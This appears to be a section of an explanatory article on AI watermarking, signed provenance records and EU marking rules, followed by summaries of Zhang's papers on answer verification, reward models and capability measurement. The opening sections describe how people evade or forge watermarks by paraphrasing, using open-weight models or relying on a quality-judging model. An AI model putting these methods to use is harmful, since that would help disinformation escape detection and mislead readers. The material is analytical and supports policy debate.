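People who run disinformation campaigns have time, money and a strong motive to avoid detection. They can paraphrase marked text, or they can generate unmarked text with an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer has released for anyone to download and that can be run without a watermark. Puccetti describes several such models as performing comparably to closed ones. People who use one have an easier task than the theorem's attacker because they have no watermark to remove.

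A weak watermark will therefore help detect only careless campaigns. It could help investigators trace posts copied straight from a chatbot, but a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the post. Attackers can also forge watermarks by copying them onto genuine photographs, as Müller and colleagues did.

A reader deciding whether to believe a report, such as one about an explosion, will usually learn more from who published it and how they know than from whether AI produced it. People can write false reports without AI, and an honest charity can use AI to translate a true report.

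### Signed provenance records

Signed provenance records are a more direct way to show where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. When a camera or program that supports it saves a picture, it attaches a note describing how it made the file. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

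A watermark detector estimates how likely it is that a pattern arose by chance, whereas a valid signature on a record shows that whoever held the signing key issued it. The signature doesn't show that the picture is truthful, since a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene.

A missing record doesn't prove anything either, because many genuine files never had one, and taking a screenshot, converting a file or saving it again can remove it. The problem is worse for text. The research centre CREATe explains that copying text into an email or a plain text editor loses all of the file's metadata, which is why Anthropic signs files but watermarks text.

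Watermarks and metadata can compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. In its guidance on images, OpenAI says that watermarks may survive more transformations while metadata gives more context, and it uses both where feasible. Signed records are most useful when a source wants people to recognise its work, because it has no reason to remove them.

Laws that require marking can also expose people who need anonymity. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a scenario from a report by WITNESS, a human rights group. A film-maker's editing software attaches her account details to every file by default. She sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom organisation, believing she is anonymous, but the file includes her name.

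### Whether a removable mark is worth requiring

Critics of the EU's approach fear that it will give people false assurance. Suppose half the texts a reader checks come from a marked model. With OpenAI's 80% detection rate and a false positive rate of 1%, a negative result lowers the chance that a text is AI-generated from 50% to about 17%. If somebody has changed a quarter of the words, the chance falls only to about 46%. A reader who then took "no watermark found" to mean that a person wrote the text would be wrong almost half the time, and the people best at evading detection would benefit most.

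Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that the EU law targets a threat that never really materialised and will weigh most heavily on people who use the tools properly, including disabled people and people writing in a second language.

Some users fear that watermarks make writing worse, but this objection to marking looks weaker. CEPA describes a Google test across almost 20 million responses in which people rated marked answers as highly as unmarked ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, one of the experts who led the drafting of the code, believes quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 200 tokens.

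The argument for requiring marks starts from the fact that most users are not attackers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a product description has little reason to remove a watermark, so a default mark can cover much ordinary output. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, judged watermarks more accurate and harder to erase or forge than other ways of identifying AI content, but accepted that a motivated person could degrade them. A legal requirement also prevents a provider from gaining customers by being the only one that doesn't mark its output.

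This argument is persuasive for training data and other uses where a missed mark does little harm, but weak for disinformation, where missed cases matter most. The benefit to ordinary readers is still mostly hypothetical because they cannot run the text detectors. If providers open them, the wording of a negative result will matter a great deal. "No watermark found" would be accurate, but "written by a human" would not be justified, because the absence of a watermark cannot show that a person wrote the text.

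## Zhang's research on measuring what language models can do

The watermark theorem assumes that an attacker can tell whether an edited answer is still good. In later papers, Zhang examines how well language models judge answers and what we can learn about their abilities from benchmark scores.

dblp, a bibliography of computer science, gives his affiliations as Carnegie Mellon University and Harvard, and lists him separately from a researcher of the same name at Qingdao University. His early co-authors include Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon, and since 2024 he has written mostly with Sham Kakade of Harvard. On the social network Bluesky in 2025, Zhang described himself as a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard. His papers from February and March 2026 still give Harvard as his affiliation.

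The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked Zhang why he cares about AI existential safety. He answered that models trained on large and varied data do well at many tasks but are hard to trust. He listed problems with robustness, privacy, fairness, interpretability and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). He wants to find and reduce harmful behaviour in models that help make important decisions. His answers don't discuss human extinction or loss of control over AI.

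### How well models check their own answers

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, a language model could improve by writing many answers, discarding those it judges wrong and training on the rest. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the discarding helps. The paper, on which Zhang is the second of six authors, appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

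Let f be the model that writes the answers, g the model that judges them, and J the average score of a set of answers. On a task with right and wrong answers, J is the share that are right. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(answers from f that g keeps) − J(all answers from f).

Suppose a model answers a maths problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then judges its own answers, approving 30 of the 40 right ones and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it approves, 30 are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 percentage points. If it had approved half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, accuracy would have stayed at 40% and the gap would have been zero.

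Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the example, accuracy rose by 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is one third. This makes it fairer to compare a weak model with one that is already 99% accurate and can gain at most one point.

The team tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. Some judgements came from the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". In others, the model reasoned before giving a score, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

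On two sets of maths problems, medium and large models had a positive gap whenever they reasoned before judging. When they scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. The smallest models got some answers right but had no positive gap with nearly all the methods.

The gap also vanished on trivia questions, and for most models on Sudoku puzzles with a four-by-four grid. These are the percentages for three Qwen-2 models:

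| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Song and colleagues had expected the trivia result, since a model that never learned who won an election can't recognise the right name any better than it can supply it. The Sudoku result surprised them, because computer scientists consider Sudoku a standard example of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, yet only the largest models benefited from filtering. It roughly tripled the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy. The team suspects that smaller models had seen plenty of maths checking in training but little Sudoku checking. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

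Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When the team trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. The models also produced less varied answers, possibly because they had rejected answers that were right but unusual.

The main limitation is that every task had a known right answer, so Song and colleagues did not test whether models can judge an essay. They also inferred the link between the relative gap and computation by comparing existing models, which differ in more than computation.

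### What the gap implies for removing watermarks

The watermark paper justifies the quality oracle on the grounds that checking is easier than producing. *Mind the Gap* finds that this holds for some tasks and models but not others, so an attacker can't assume it. Song and colleagues don't draw this comparison themselves or cite the watermark paper.

The trivia result matters for any text that contains facts. A judge that can't identify the correct date may approve an edit that replaces it with a wrong one. An attacker could avoid this by leaving names and numbers unchanged, but restricting the edits makes it harder for the walk to reach other good answers.

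Song and colleagues also paired different models as writer and judge. The gap grew when the judge was stronger and shrank when the writer was stronger, because a strong writer's mistakes are harder to spot. When a small model checked a larger one, the gap was not always positive. This is a problem for the theorem's attacker, who is supposed to be weaker than the watermarked model. An attacker who asks the watermarked model itself to judge has a better chance. The relative gap also grew with computation, which fits the 2023 forecast that stronger models will help the attacker.

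Each round of the tournaments generally improved accuracy by less than the one before, because the judge is more likely to be wrong about answers that survive several rounds. A random walk also relies on the same judge repeatedly, so it may drift towards texts whose faults the judge can't detect.

None of this rules out a quality oracle, since an attacker compares a text with a slightly edited version of it, and even a model that can't solve Sudoku may easily notice a broken sentence. The UCLA experiments provide more direct evidence, and the best judge in them scored 77.4% against human verdicts. *Mind the Gap* helps explain why a judge's accuracy might vary so much with the subject and with the model that wrote the text. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to keep only answers that pass several kinds of check. Doing so raised the gap for the largest Qwen-2 model from at most 2.5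 points to 3.65.

### Training a judge without human ratings

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons made by people, but these are expensive and often inconsistent. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced these comparisons with ordinary web text about mathematics. Zhang is the last of seven authors.

Their program cuts each passage in two. It treats the real second half as the better answer to the first half, and the second halves of other passages as worse answers. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons at no cost. For each comparison, training reduces

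−log σ(score of real continuation − score of other continuation), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The penalty is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and falls to about 0.13 when the real continuation scores two points higher.

Training on 11 million tokens, very little by current standards, raised accuracy on a benchmark of answer comparisons by up to 7.7 percentage points overall and 16.1 on maths. It also raised accuracy on safety questions by 5.4 points, although the training text was about maths. When the program cut passages only between sentences, the overall gain was just 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues think that cutting mid-sentence kept more neighbouring pieces of the same document in a batch, which made the wrong continuations harder to rule out.

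Harel-Canada and colleagues had doubted that models trained to produce plausible continuations would make good judges. Fan and colleagues found that plausible continuations alone can at least improve a judge. But they call the work a pilot study, and they report the highest gains reached during training, compared with the same model before it had learned to score anything. The wrong continuations are also real text from elsewhere, so the training never includes a false statement written to fit the passage, which is what a judge of factual writing most needs to catch.

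### Inferring abilities from benchmark scores

A benchmark score doesn't show which ability produced it. A model may fail a maths test because it can't do the maths or because it didn't follow the instructions for presenting the answer. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), with Zhang as the last of four authors, tried to separate such causes in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, for more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks.

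Most models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so two skills can be correlated across the leaderboard even if improving one doesn't improve the other. Suppose every version of base model A scores about 40% on following instructions and 20% on maths, while every version of base model B scores about 60% and 40%. The two scores rise together, but this may be only because B is the stronger model. Teaching a version of A to follow instructions might do nothing for its maths. Jin and colleagues therefore analyse the versions of each base model separately.

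They assume that each ability is a weighted sum of the abilities that influence it, plus an independent influence of its own:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢzⱼ + εᵢ.

The weights w may differ between base models. The benchmark scores are weighted sums of the abilities, with weights that must be the same for all base models. For each base model, the method first finds combinations of scores that vary independently among its fine-tuned versions. It then looks for one order of abilities and one conversion from scores to abilities that fit all the base models.

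With four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, the method identified three abilities. In their summary of the paper, Jin and colleagues label them general reasoning, instruction following and advanced mathematics, based on the benchmarks each ability tracks most closely. General reasoning influences the other two, and instruction following influences mathematics.

The causal reading assumes straight-line relations, which must break down as scores approach 100%. It also assumes that the separate influences are independent, which they may not be, because a developer who adds better instruction data may add better maths data at the same time. The leaderboard contains only models that people chose to submit, and many of them are Qwen models, which behave unusually on maths. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis that also infers abilities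 from Open LLM Leaderboard scores, warns that a purely observational model limits causal conclusions.

Jin and colleagues checked one of these risks by adding two more base models. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, but the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the link between those two is much less certain.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard maths problems rose. This supports the link that had held up, but it doesn't show that the models became better at maths. They suggest that some reported gains in maths may come from following instructions better. That is a reason for caution when choosing a judge by its benchmark scores.

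### Predicting scores from training computation

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jikai Jin and two colleagues asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of training computation. They used scores from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Zhang and Jin are joint first authors.

Two models built with the same computation can score very differently, depending on what their developers did after the initial training. The team therefore estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of computation do not exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

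score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz),

where z is the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in the initial training, and the other letters are constants fitted for each benchmark. The curve rises with computation and levels off at y₀ + L. For 10²⁴ operations, it gives 83% on instruction following, 70% on a set of varied reasoning tasks, 56% on a broad test of knowledge and 54% on hard maths.

The team tested whether the curves last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. About 98% of the newer models should have scored on or below the curve. The actual share differed by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that doesn't account for computation. An error of 2.2 points is still large when only 2% of models are meant to score above the curve. If the share below is too low by that much, about 4.2% of models would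 be above it, more than twice as many as intended.

The relation stayed fairly stable for four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, with errors within two points. It shifted most for hard maths, where newer models scored above the curve, and less for instruction following. In a separate estimate based on model size, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on hard maths between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on an old maths curve would badly underestimate how well a small model can do at maths.

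The team checked whether leaked test questions could explain some of the progress in maths. They used 90 results from leading models on a 2025 competition to test whether models scored higher after its questions became public than their scores on an older maths test would predict. They found no clear sign of this (p = 0.15), but 90 results may be too few to detect a modest effect.

The curves describe what developers have achieved so far. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method could raise the limit. A developer with the same computation but less skill may fall well short of it. Keeping the curves current may not require full testing, since the team could recover nearly the same ones with about 20% of the testing budget.

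### Comparing the stages of training

Leaderboard models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which training decision caused which result. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, avoided this problem by training more than 100 models themselves, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and changing one stage of training at a time. Zhang is the last of the paper's nine authors. According to Qi, the NeurIPS conference selected it for an oral presentation in 2025.

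The gains from each training stage shrank as the team extended it. A model with 1 billion parameters improved from about 46% to 52% on simple language tests when its training text grew from 20 to 80 billion tokens. Doubling the text to 160 billion tokens added less than one percentage point.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded models for correct answers to maths problems. Longer training increased the share of correct answers among 16 attempts at a problem. But beyond a certain point, the number of problems a model could solve at least once in 16 attempts fell. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve.

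They also found that scores from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters tracked the small models' accuracy well on most tasks, with correlations of roughly 0.62 to 0.84, but only weakly on a test of common-sense knowledge. A judge can therefore help rank models even if it is unreliable on some subjects, though this reward model was larger than the models it judged.

The controlled design makes these findings easier to interpret than those of the leaderboard studies, but it limited the team to small models. They also tested only one reinforcement learning method and concentrated on reasoning tasks, so the results may not apply to much larger models or to safety training.
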